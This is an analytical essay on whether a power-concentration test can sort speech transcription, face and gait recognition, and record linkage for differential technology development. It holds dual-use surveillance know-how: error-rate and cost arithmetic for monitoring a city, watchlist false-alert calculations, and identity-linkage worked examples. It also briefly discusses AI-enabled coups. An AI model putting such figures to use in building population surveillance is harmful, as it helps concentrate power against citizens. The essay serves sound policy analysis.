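# Speech transcription, face and gait recognition, and record linkage: can a power-concentration criterion classify them?

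## The question: sorting AI capabilities by their effect on power

Computers now do speech transcription, face and gait recognition, and record linkage cheaply and in bulk. Transcription software turns speech into text, which lets doctors dictate notes. Recognition software matches a face or a gait (a way of walking) to a person, and passport gates use it to check travellers' faces. Record linkage means deciding which entries in different datasets refer to the same person, and epidemiologists use it to follow patients from hospital files into death registers. A government can use the same three capabilities to build a system for watching its whole population.

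Some researchers want to influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive, so that those that reduce risk come early and those that increase it come late. One risk they have in mind is that AI will concentrate power in very few hands, so a natural test for any capability is whether it contributes to that concentration. The test is hard to apply to speech transcription, face and gait recognition, and record linkage. The same transcription software, for example, can write captions for deaf viewers and transcripts of intercepted calls. It is unclear whether any coherent version of the test can pick out surveillance without also counting against most software that processes speech, images and text.

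### The order in which technologies arrive

The proposal is called differential technological development, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, someone will probably develop it even if it is banned. But people can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics first and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

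Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapt the idea for research funders and regulators. They propose advancing three kinds of protective technology, which they call safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, gives examples in his own chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing itself, as code locks do on nuclear weapons. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, reduces the harm without changing the dangerous thing. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less danger. The approach depends on foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that both are sometimes possible.

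In this literature, calling a technology "risk-increasing" is a judgement about its relative priority, not a call to ban it. A funder who classes a technology this way may give the next grant to something else, or wait until a safeguard exists. Sandbrink and colleagues allow for halting some technologies, but they offer their approach as one way to generate options, which wider governance then has to weigh. The peer-reviewed version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al 2024), keeps the same limited scope. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives a practical reason for that limit. Bans tended to work where the technology needed large and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail where the technology needed little infrastructure, the incentives were strong and many parties had a stake. Transcription software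 needs very little infrastructure. Calling it risk-increasing would leave captions legal and, at most, lead a laboratory or public funder to give lower priority to better transcription of distant, noisy, overlapping voices.

William MacAskill applied the idea to AI in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note that he describes as work in progress. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He was replying to proposals to put all frontier AI development under one international project, which he objected would stop the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He proposed sorting capabilities into three groups instead. Governments would limit those that pose major risks and permit those that are broadly beneficial, such as AI for cancer screening. They would use grants, prizes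 and advance purchase commitments to encourage those that help society deal with the risks from the rest, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis or finding agreements between rivals.

MacAskill wants legal restrictions on the capabilities in the "limit" group, which makes it harsher than ordinary differential development. He keeps the group small. Its central member is the ability to automate AI research, because a developer with it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He treats this as the main route from AI to concentrated power. The international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a threshold of computing power and are also meant to automate AI research or develop other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. He concedes that nobody can say precisely which capabilities are covered, but replies that financial fraud is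 illegal even though no statute lists every form of it. This reply is somewhat persuasive for giant training runs, since only a handful of companies can afford them and inspectors can watch that many, but much less so for transcription or face recognition, where there are many developers and the models are small.

None of MacAskill's lists includes transcription, recognition or linkage. His permitted group does include cancer screening, which relies on the same general skill of interpreting images as face recognition. Bostrom put surveillance as a whole among the technologies to promote "as vigorously as possible", because it makes necessary regulation easier to enforce. In a footnote he concedes that dictators could use it, and asks for transparency in both directions, so that citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*,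 finds this placing remarkable and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He also reports that well-informed people disagree in the same way over missile shields, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering, with each side calling its own answer obvious. Since Bostrom, who coined the term "differential technological development", and Nielsen, a careful reader of his paper, disagree about surveillance, appealing to what is plainly dangerous will not settle where its components belong, but a stated criterion might.

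### What counts as concentrated power

Two recent definitions help specify the power test. The first comes from *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. She considers only human holders of power and leaves AI systems that take power for themselves to other profiles. Her definition is strict enough that a group that used AI to seize a national government would not yet meet it, since no government today makes all of the important decisions. Hadshar treats such a seizure as a step towards extreme power concentration.

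Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start one level down, with power itself. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, they take it to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme concentration then has three components, all of them necessary:

- AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire power.
- The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
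- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definitions differ on whether concentrated power must be hard to reverse. Stead and Hobbs make this part of the definition, while Hadshar treats it as a likely effect of concentrated power and one reason to fear it. A clique that ran the world for ten years and then lost control would therefore meet only Hadshar's definition. The definitions also differ on what the many must lose. Suppose AI made it possible for a few rival states to rule most of humanity and permanently deny their populations any political say. This would come close to what Stead and Hobbs describe, but whether it met Hadshar's definition would depend on whether the rulers and their circles were few enough to count as a small number of people.

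The second definition is more useful for surveillance because it identifies where surveillance would have its effect. Stead and Hobbs list mass surveillance among the means of political disempowerment, and automated surveillance among the means of coercion. They also describe a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens. Such a government doesn't need better software than anyone else has, because it already has the police.

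Both definitions describe an end state, but a test for sorting capabilities has to track the direction of change. Suppose a government taps its opponents' phones, arrests their organisers, wins every election for fifteen years and then falls to a palace coup. Neither definition counts this as *extreme* concentration, but a useful criterion has to cover it. The working definition of power concentration therefore has to be broader, as a shift of control over important decisions to few people, with weaker checks on them. The extreme cases are those in which this shift has gone furthest.

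### Skill, system and use

People who argue about whether "transcription" concentrates power are often judging different things. One may mean a model, another a product that contains the model, and a third a government ministry's use of that product.

OpenAI's *Whisper*, a family of speech-recognition models from 2022, transcribes speech in dozens of languages and translates it into English. Anyone can download the models, which range from 39 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, small by current AI standards. In the documentation, OpenAI expects the models to improve accessibility tools but acknowledges that they could also help more actors build surveillance technology or scale up what they have. It cautions against transcribing people without their consent and says that it cannot restrict the models to intended uses after release.

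A system is something people build from skills. For example, a contractor might sell a call-monitoring platform that takes in audio from a telephone network, transcribes and translates it, attaches each transcript to a subscriber's number, stores everything for years, and alerts an operator when certain names or phrases come up. Transcription is only one part of this platform, and the contractor may have downloaded that part for free.

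The use is defined by who does what to whom. For example, an interior ministry could buy the platform and use it to track an opposition party's officials in the months before an election. A bank could buy the same product to check its own sales calls, with a recorded notice at the start of each one. The software could be identical in both cases.

A criterion can apply to any of these levels, and the choice of level determines who could use it and when. A research funder sees only the skill, an export licensing office sees the system and perhaps the buyer, and a court or parliamentary committee may see the use, usually after the fact. The levels also overlap somewhat. OpenAI notes that Whisper models may recognise some specific individuals without further training, which goes beyond transcription. He, Qi and colleagues observe in *The Model Hears You* that newer audio models process speech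 directly, without a separate transcription step, and so retain intonation and cues to a speaker's identity that a transcript would lose.

### Four demands on a criterion

A criterion worth having should meet four demands.

1. It marks population-wide surveillance, meaning the monitoring of most people in a place whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. A test that misses this case has under-breadth: it spares what it should mark.
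2. It spares ordinary perception and language skills, such as captioning a lecture, reading a scan or searching an archive. A test that marks these has over-breadth.
3. Somebody can apply it before deployment, on facts available at that point.
4. It still works when people recombine the parts, so that nobody can carry a system past it in pieces.

Differential development requires early judgement because nobody can change the order in which technologies arrive after they have arrived. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one before anybody had built it, because its greater energy was the whole point of the device. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose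 technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed, and hearing and reading are clearly general-purpose capabilities.

The demand about recombination comes from a worry, which Forethought published alongside the proposal, that third parties might take a model with permitted capabilities and train it further to give it prohibited ones. Further training may not need much data. The Whisper documentation, for example, points developers to a guide for adapting the model with as little as five hours of labelled audio. A builder of surveillance systems may not have to retrain anything, since connecting one permitted tool to another can be enough.

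It is easy to meet any one of these demands alone. A criterion that flags every capability that could ever help with surveillance would catch all the surveillance technologies, but also most of computer science. Classifying capabilities only after seeing what the interior ministry does with them would be far more accurate, but too late to affect what anyone develops.

### The component dilemma

The criterion is hardest to apply to the individual components of a system. The call-monitoring platform needs transcription, translation, storage, search and a way to link a voice or phone number to a named person. Removing any one of them would stop the platform from working or make it work much less well.

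One rule would count every necessary part of a surveillance system as risk-increasing. Transcription and translation would then count. Image recognition would count too, because camera networks need software that detects people, and so would text recognition, because systems that read letters or identity papers need it. The same reasoning would extend to databases and electricity. The rule would also make the cancer-screening model suspect because it can analyse images.

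The opposite rule would count a component only if it amounts to surveillance by itself. No component does, since transcription only turns speech into text and a search index holds whatever its owner puts into it. Every component would therefore be approved, and a contractor could buy or download them one by one and build a surveillance platform entirely from approved components.

Nuclear weapons largely avoid this dilemma. Most of their parts also have ordinary uses, but the weapons need fissile material, which is rare, expensive to refine and of little use for most other purposes, so controls can focus on it. It is much less clear whether surveillance has an equivalent. Transcription is a poor candidate. Linking a face or voice to a name and a file is a better one, though hospitals and statistical offices also link records.

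The relative sense of "risk-increasing" eases the dilemma somewhat. A funder deciding what to speed up can ask how much more surveillance would result if a part improved, rather than whether the part is necessary. A necessary part may already be good enough that further progress changes little. OpenAI makes this kind of claim about Whisper, saying it expects that in practice the cost of transcription is not what limits surveillance projects. If so, better transcription adds little to the danger, even if transcription is essential. But OpenAI released the model, and the documentation gives no evidence for the claim. The claim is also about those who conduct surveillance today, and what limits a ministry with thousands of paid listeners may be quite different from what limits one with twelve.

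A criterion therefore has to rely on something other than necessity, and there are at least five candidates. The first is whether a capability replaces the human helpers that someone conducting surveillance would otherwise need. The second is whether its next improvement mainly helps monitor people without their consent. The third is whether a system identifies people across a population and links them to lasting records. The fourth is who uses the system on whom, and under what checks. The fifth is whether the stronger party gains more even when everyone has equal access.

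## How transcription, face and gait recognition, and record linkage work

Whether any of these criteria can work depends partly on which parts a hospital's software shares with a surveillance agency's, how often each part makes mistakes, and how much it costs to run. Transcription is now cheap and fairly accurate. Face recognition is also accurate, but searching a crowd produces far more false alarms than checking a passport. Gait recognition works much worse outside the laboratory, and record linkage still relies on a statistical model from 1969.

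### Speech: from audio to text

A speech-recognition model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a neural network that turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers describing the speech in it. The decoder turns these numbers into text. Some decoders choose a character for each slice separately and merge the repeats, which is very fast. Others produce the text piece by piece, with each piece based partly on the words before it, which is slower but helps with words that sound alike.

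The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the model's transcript with a correct one, counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "send the money to Anna on Friday" and the model transcribes this as "send money to Hannah on Friday". The transcript has one deletion and one substitution in seven spoken words, so the word error rate is 29%. The missing "the" counts as much as the wrong name, although only the wrong name matters to someone searching for Anna.

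*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on the same recordings. In its March 2026 figures, the best average word error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on longer English recordings. The best average across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese was 2.67%, but those recordings are of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings and other spontaneous speech. No test set consists of private phone calls or conversations recorded from across a street, so error rates for intercepted speech could be much higher.

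The price of transcription depends mainly on speed. Srivastav and colleagues ran the open models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The most accurate model on short English clips transcribed 525 hours of audio per hour of computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the processor, transcribing an hour of speech costs about 0.4 cents. A faster model, with a word error rate of 6.05%, transcribed 3,390 hours of audio per hour, which lowers the cost to about 0.06 cents. With Whisper's large model, an hour of speech would cost about 1.4 cents.

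Commercial services charge more than the cost of the computing alone. OpenAI launched its hosted version of Whisper in 2023 at 0.6 cents a minute, or 36 cents an hour. Human transcribers typically charge a dollar or more per minute. These prices cover only the conversion to text, and anyone monitoring a whole city would also have to pay for collecting and storing the audio. Still, they lend some support to OpenAI's view that the cost of transcription isn't what limits surveillance projects, at least for languages the models handle well.

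Language coverage limits speech transcription less than it used to. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of free models from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech-recognition system had covered before. The encoder first learns from 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, so it needs far less transcribed speech afterwards. The researchers count errors per character instead of per word. In one evaluation, the largest model got at most one character in ten wrong in 78% of the 1,570 languages tested.

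Accuracy still depends heavily on how much transcribed speech exists for a language. The average character error rate was about 3% for languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18% for those with less than 10 hours. At a 10% character error rate, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one error if errors fell at random. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, and a rough transcript can still be good enough to find the recordings that mention a subject.

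Keren and colleagues also tested whether a model could transcribe languages it had not been trained on. They held back 32 languages and gave the model ten short recordings with transcripts as examples. The character error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a model given no examples. The researchers want small communities to be able to add their own languages and search their own oral archives. But an interior ministry with no staff who spoke the language could use the same method to monitor one of those communities.

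A transcript alone does not show who is speaking. Diarisation software splits a recording into turns by different voices without naming anyone. Speaker-recognition software compares each voice with recordings of known people. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on interviews with celebrities. This means that, at one setting, the system wrongly accepted 0.87% of non-matching pairs and wrongly rejected 0.87% of matching ones. Picking one voice out of many is hard even at this error rate, because a search through 10,000 known voices would produce about 87 false matches. An operator would need a much stricter setting, which would miss more real matches. Newer models have lower error rates. On a telephone network, it is often easier to look up the subscriber's name from the number.

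Doctors use software with many of the same parts. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two groups got software that recorded consultations and drafted the notes, and a third carried on as before. One product modestly reduced the time physicians spent on each note, by about 9.5% relative to the third group, while the other made no clear difference.

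A scribe of this kind needs a microphone, a transcription model and a way to tell the doctor's voice from the patient's. The call-monitoring platform also transcribes speech and separates voices, but it intercepts calls and indexes many people's conversations as well. A better transcription model would improve both systems.

### Faces: from picture to match

Passport gates and cameras that search crowds use much the same software, which works in four steps:

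1. A detector finds the faces in an image.
2. The software turns and crops each face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. A neural network converts the cropped face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people, so that two pictures of one person get similar lists and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones.
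4. The software compares two embeddings, calculates a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

The first step alone identifies nobody, and ordinary cameras use it to focus. The operator chooses the threshold in the last step. Raising it reduces false matches but misses more real ones. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the scores are not probabilities. Each developer uses its own scale, so a score of 0.9 from one product can't be compared with a score of 0.9 from another.

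Verification checks a person against one claimed identity, as a passport gate does, while identification searches for a person among many. In the simplest design, an identification system runs the verification comparison once for every face in its gallery (the set of stored faces) and sorts the scores. The two tasks are close enough that NIST (2019) let developers enter its identification test only after they had shown high accuracy at verification. A regulator could not easily allow the verification model and forbid the identification model, because they may be the same model, with only the gallery and a small amount of surrounding code differing between the two systems.

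NIST runs the main independent tests of face recognition. Its 2025 guide describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in NIST's test of searching a gallery of 12 million people. It also claimed over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photographs. The announcement gives no error rates, but they were already low in earlier tests. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the same company correctly identified 99.88% of faces in a 12-million-person test in 2023. In 2024 ID Tech Wire reported that another vendor, Innovatrics, missed only 0.11% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one in a thousand searches for someone outside the gallery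 gave a false alarm.

Most of these tests use mugshots, visa photographs or pictures from border posts, where people usually face the camera. A camera above a street takes worse pictures, and NIST says that poor photographs lead to more missed matches. High accuracy at a border is therefore only weak evidence of high accuracy in a crowd.

#### A worked example: one camera and 100,000 passers-by

Suppose the police put a camera in a railway station and search every face against a watchlist of 10,000 people. The false-match rate is one in a million per comparison, a rate at which NIST also reports verification results, as ROC (2025), an American vendor, shows in its summary of them. Each passer-by who isn't on the list has 10,000 chances to match somebody who is. The chance of at least one false match is

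1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If 100,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, the other 99,990 set off about 995 false alerts. If the system finds 9 of the 10 listed people, it produces 1,004 alerts, of which 9 are correct. That is under 1%.

Now suppose that 100,000 impostors try to pass a verification gate with the same software, each claiming to be one other person. Each impostor gets one comparison, so the expected number of false matches is 0.1. The software and threshold are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from making 10,000 comparisons per person instead of one.

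A stricter threshold greatly reduces false alerts. In NIST's demographic test, each algorithm runs at a threshold that gives women from Eastern Europe a false-match rate of roughly 6.3 in 100 million. If the station camera achieved that rate and still found 9 of the 10 listed people, it would produce about 63 false alerts, and one alert in eight would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in 110 million.

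The same threshold can produce very different false-match rates for different groups of people. In NIST's test, one algorithm's rate was about 60 times as high for West African women as for European women, while another's was only about 4 times as high. With the first algorithm, if the crowd and the watchlist both consisted of West African women, the 63 false alerts would become about 3,700. These differences appear even with good photographs, so better cameras alone wouldn't remove them.

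The arithmetic also assumes that the system compares each face with every entry separately. Some newer systems organise the gallery into an index and search that instead, and NIST reports that their false alarms may not increase with the size of the gallery. An operator of such a system would get fewer false alerts than the example suggests, but would have to measure how many.

#### Who checks the alerts

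The share of people in front of the camera who are on the list also affects how many matches are wrong. At an aircraft gate almost everyone is on the passenger list, so most matches are correct, and the airline bears much of the burden of a mistake. Almost nobody at a football stadium is on the watchlist, so most alerts can be wrong even with good software, and NIST expects bystanders to bear the consequences. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a watchlist system that generated thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023 the commission banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

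Someone has to check each alert or act on it unchecked. Police investigators have traditionally had the system return a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps the top eight, without applying a threshold. A person then compares those faces with the photograph. This works for one crime-scene picture but not for 100,000 passers-by. A lower false-match rate therefore reduces the staff the operator needs as well as the number of mistakes. Going from 995 false alerts to 63 cuts the checking by more than 90%. That saving is directly relevant to a criterion based on whether a capability replaces human helpers.

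Searching a whole population is even harder. If the gallery held 60 million residents and the false-match rate were one in a million, each search would return about 60 wrong people. The operator would then need other information, such as an address, to choose among the candidates.

### Gait: from a walk to a match

Gait recognition can work when a face is hidden or too far away. The software finds a walking person in each frame of a video and reduces the figure to a silhouette or a pose, which records the positions of joints such as the hips, knees and ankles. A neural network turns the sequence into an embedding, which is then compared in the same way as a face embedding. Silhouettes keep the body's shape but also include coats and bags. Poses leave out most of the clothing but depend on finding the joints correctly, which is difficult in small or blurred images.

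Researchers usually measure gait recognition by rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. For years they worked mainly with laboratory recordings. CASIA-B, a standard set, contains 124 people filmed from 11 angles while walking normally, carrying a bag and wearing a different coat. *GaitSet* (Chao et al., 2019) reached 95.0% on this set for normal walking, 87.2% with a bag and 70.4% with a different coat. When Zheng and colleagues tested the same method in 2022 on Gait3D, a set of recordings from supermarket cameras, its rank-1 accuracy was below 50%.

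Newer methods have closed part of the gap within a few years. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW, a dataset with 26,345 people and 882 cameras. At those rates, the top match is still the wrong person in about one search in five.

Even these figures probably overstate how well gait recognition works. According to *GaitSnippet* (2025), the GREW recordings all come from a single day, so most people presumably wear the same clothes throughout, and a system can score well partly by matching clothes. In tests outside the laboratory, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 64.8% on the clothing portion. The galleries are also small. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) gives 1,000 people for the Gait3D test set, whereas a city would have hundreds of thousands. Rank-1 accuracy also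 assumes that the person is in the gallery, so it doesn't measure how often the system would mistake a stranger for somebody on file, the error that overwhelmed the station camera.

For now, gait recognition is more useful for following a person from one camera to the next over an afternoon than for naming a stranger, because there are fewer candidates to compare and the person is usually wearing the same clothes. If any one camera got a clear view of the face, an operator could then attach a name to the whole route.

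Rehabilitation clinics use the first half of the same process. *OpenCap* (Uhlrich, Falisse and colleagues, 2023) describes free software that estimates a person's joint movements, and the forces behind them, from two or more smartphone videos. In a field study with 100 participants, a clinician using it produced these estimates 25 times faster than a motion-capture laboratory would, at less than 1% of the cost. A clinic can therefore measure how a patient walks without sending them to a specialist centre.

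OpenCap and a pose-based surveillance system both have to find a person in a video and locate the joints. A clinic using OpenCap already knows who the patient is and wants to measure how their walk changes between visits. Gait recognition has to ignore those changes and find whatever stays the same. It also needs a gallery of other people's walks, which the clinic doesn't need. Better pose estimation helps with both tasks, while better gait embeddings mostly help with recognition. Gait embeddings are therefore one of the few techniques here whose next improvement might mainly help identify people without their cooperation.

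### Record linkage: from entries to people

Two datasets may describe the same person without sharing an identity number. One may have a misspelt surname, and the other an old address. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, set out the statistical model that many linkage programs still use. It needs two probabilities for each field, such as surname:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change their names and make typing errors.
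- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, by coincidence.

The ratio m/u measures how strongly agreement on a field points to a match. Statisticians usually convert it to a weight, log₂(m/u), so that they can add weights across fields instead of multiplying ratios. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. When two records disagree on a field, its weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

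Fellegi and Sunter then set two cut-offs on the total weight. The program links pairs above the upper cut-off and rejects pairs below the lower one, and clerks review those in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to review. Better data reduces the human work, as it does in face recognition.

#### A worked example: one record in a population of 60 million

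Suppose an agency has one person's record and wants to find that person in a register of 60 million people, which it knows includes them. Before the agency compares any fields, the odds that a randomly chosen entry is the right one are about 1 to 60 million. The chance that two strangers share a birth date is about 1 in 25,550, the number of days in 70 years.

| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
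| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,550 | 24,273 | 14.6 |
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 9.8 |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 13.0 |

Assume that the fields are independent, so that agreement on one doesn't make agreement on another more likely. If an entry agrees on birth date and surname, the odds become

24,273 × 900 / 60,000,000 ≈ 0.36,

which is a probability of about 27%. Counting people gives the same answer. About 2.3 strangers in the register would share both details by coincidence, so the agency can't yet be confident that it has the right person.

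If the postcodes also agree, the odds rise 8,000-fold, to about 2,900 to 1. If they differ, perhaps because the person has moved, the probability of a match falls from 27% to about 7%. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. If one person in a hundred shared the surname, agreement on birth date and surname would give a probability of only about 3.5%.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. Twins, for example, share a birth date and often a surname and postcode. If one person in a hundred has a twin with the same surname at the same address, the odds after all three fields fall from about 2,900 to 1 to just under 100 to 1. For most people, these three fields are still enough to match records, even though none of them is secret. Adding a forename would usually tell twins apart.

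Record linkage also takes little computing. Comparing every entry in one register of 60 million with every entry in another of the same size would take 3.6 quadrillion comparisons, so programs compare only entries that have the same value in a chosen field, a shortcut called blocking. If they require the same birth date, each record has only about 2,350 candidates. This misses the 5% of true matches in which one of the dates is wrong, so many programs repeat the search with a different field.

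#### Linked health records and linked surveillance files

Linked records let medical researchers answer questions that no single dataset could. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Hviid and colleagues (2019) linked Danish vaccination records to diagnosis records for 657,461 children, 6,517 of whom had been diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were no more likely to have been diagnosed with autism than unvaccinated children. Because the study could include almost every child born in Denmark to a Danish-born mother over more than a decade, it was large enough to check for effects in small groups as well.

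Denmark gives every resident an identity number, so these researchers could join the files on that number instead of weighing evidence from surnames and postcodes. A government that wants to watch its population can do the same if it issues such numbers and requires them for phone contracts, bank accounts and train tickets. Withholding better linkage software from a government that does this would make little difference, because any database can join two tables on a shared number.

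Where there is no shared number, linkage can make up for weak recognition, because the Fellegi–Sunter calculation can treat a face match as one more field. If a face system finds the right person 90% of the time and has a false-match rate of one in a million, a match multiplies the odds by 900,000. In a register of 60 million people, any one matching entry still has only about a 1.5% chance of being correct, because the search also returns about 60 wrong people. If the camera stands at the door of a block of flats, the agency can also guess the person's postcode. With the same m and u for postcode as before, the odds that an entry matching on both is correct are about 120 to 1 in favour, though relatives who look alike and live together would lower that figure. Neither the face match nor the postcode alone comes close to identifying the person.

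## The view that the capabilities themselves favour the watcher

One response to the component dilemma is to judge the capabilities themselves, before anyone builds a system from them. On this view, transcription, recognition and linkage favour whoever is watching, however many harmless uses they also have. States could tap telephones, photograph crowds and keep files long before they had AI, but they needed a great many people to listen to the tapes, look at the photographs and compare the files. States had to pay these people, who could refuse the work or tell outsiders about it.

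### How many people a secret police needed

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is a well-documented example. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 full-time employees, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's estimate that it also had about 189,000 informers that year, in a country of 16 million. Employees and informers together made up roughly one person in 55.

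Many of these people did no spying themselves. In its reader on the Stasi, the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, counts about 4,500 informers who supervised other informers, and some 30,000 arrangements under which people lent their flats, telephones or letterboxes for secret contacts. The informers also varied greatly in usefulness. Some reported on every neighbour, while others passed on only as much as their consciences allowed. Some people refused to inform at all, and in the 1980s many informers got out, some by confiding in a friend or a pastor, after which the Stasi could no longer use them.

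The Stasi had a separate department for telephone tapping, Department 26. Schmole's history of the department, *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, puts its staff at more than 400 in Berlin and about 600 in the districts at the end of 1989. On one day in October 1978, one of its units monitored 14 lines between East and West Berlin and recorded 783 calls. The staff found 33 pieces of information they considered important, including one plan to flee the country, as well as 92 reports of moods and opinions. They had to listen to the calls to find this material, although most contained nothing they wanted.

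From 1978 the department had machines that recorded calls automatically, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. By the early 1980s it still lacked the staff and equipment to carry out all its monitoring orders inside East Germany, partly because its work abroad had grown so much. Tape was so scarce that staff transcribed calls in order to reuse it. Collection is much cheaper now, so the need for staff is a larger part of the remaining constraint.

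The Stasi also had to watch the people who carried out its surveillance. The same department monitored the ministry's secret meeting places to check on informers, and it watched employees it suspected of breaching their duties. Schmole describes two officers who reported colleagues in 1983 for stealing a video game and other items from a flat they were preparing to bug.

This dependence on other people is central to a broader argument about AI and power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. A government with such systems could expand surveillance and target more opponents without winning over the staff who now do that work.

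Davidson and his co-authors write about AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass top human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyber offence. Transcription software does much less, but that is enough to replace a human listener, and nobody has to make it loyal because it transcribes whatever audio it receives. Their argument therefore applies to transcription in a much narrower form. A ministry with good software needs fewer listeners, but it still needs police officers to make arrests, and they can refuse.

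### What it would cost to listen to a city

Suppose a government records ten minutes of speech a day from each of a city's one million residents. That comes to

1,000,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 167,000 hours a day.

A listener can hear eight hours of speech in a shift, so the government would need about 20,800 listeners working each day, or one for every 48 residents. If each listener had two days off a week, it would have to employ about 29,200.

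A processor that rents for $2 an hour can transcribe 525 hours of audio in that time. At that rate, software could transcribe the whole city's speech for about $635 a day, and fourteen processors running around the clock could keep up. At OpenAI's price of 36 cents per hour of audio, the same work would cost about $60,000 a day. Each human listener would have to work for less than $3 a shift to match OpenAI's price, and for about 3 cents a shift to match the rented processors.

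However, a transcript is only useful if someone reads it or a program searches it. At 150 spoken words a minute, the city produces 1.5 billion words a day. Reading at 250 words a minute is only two-thirds faster than listening, so the government would still need 12,500 readers. Most of the saving comes from software that picks out the few conversations worth reading.

| How staff review the city's speech | People needed each day |
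|---|---|
| Listen to everything | 20,800 |
| Read every transcript | 12,500 |
| Listen to the 4.2% that software selects | 880 |
| Listen to the 0.1% that software selects | 21 |

The 4.2% is the share of calls in which the Stasi unit found something important (33 of 783), applied here to minutes of speech. The Stasi had chosen those lines because it expected to learn something from them, so the share in a whole city would probably be lower. The figures also depend on the software selecting the right conversations. A poor filter would either miss what the government wanted or send its staff thousands of hours of irrelevant conversation.

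A smaller staff also means fewer people who might talk. If each listener independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88% with 20,800 listeners and about 8% with 880. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only illustrative, but at any similarly low rate, the risk of exposure falls steeply as the staff shrinks.

Cheap transcription also matters more to governments with few listeners than to those with many. A ministry with twelve listeners can hear 96 hours of speech a day, which covers 576 people at ten minutes each. With software that selects one minute in a thousand for them to hear, the same twelve could cover 576,000 people. A ministry with thousands of listeners would save money, but it could already monitor most of the people it cared about.

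### The labour-replacement criterion

These calculations suggest a labour-replacement criterion, under which a skill increases risk if it lets a few people watch many without needing many human helpers. Its main attraction is that people can apply it early. A research funder can estimate how many hours of listening or looking a model would replace before a ministry misuses it, and without knowing who will use it. The criterion also identifies a way surveillance could concentrate power, by reducing the number of people who have to go along with a ruler's wishes.

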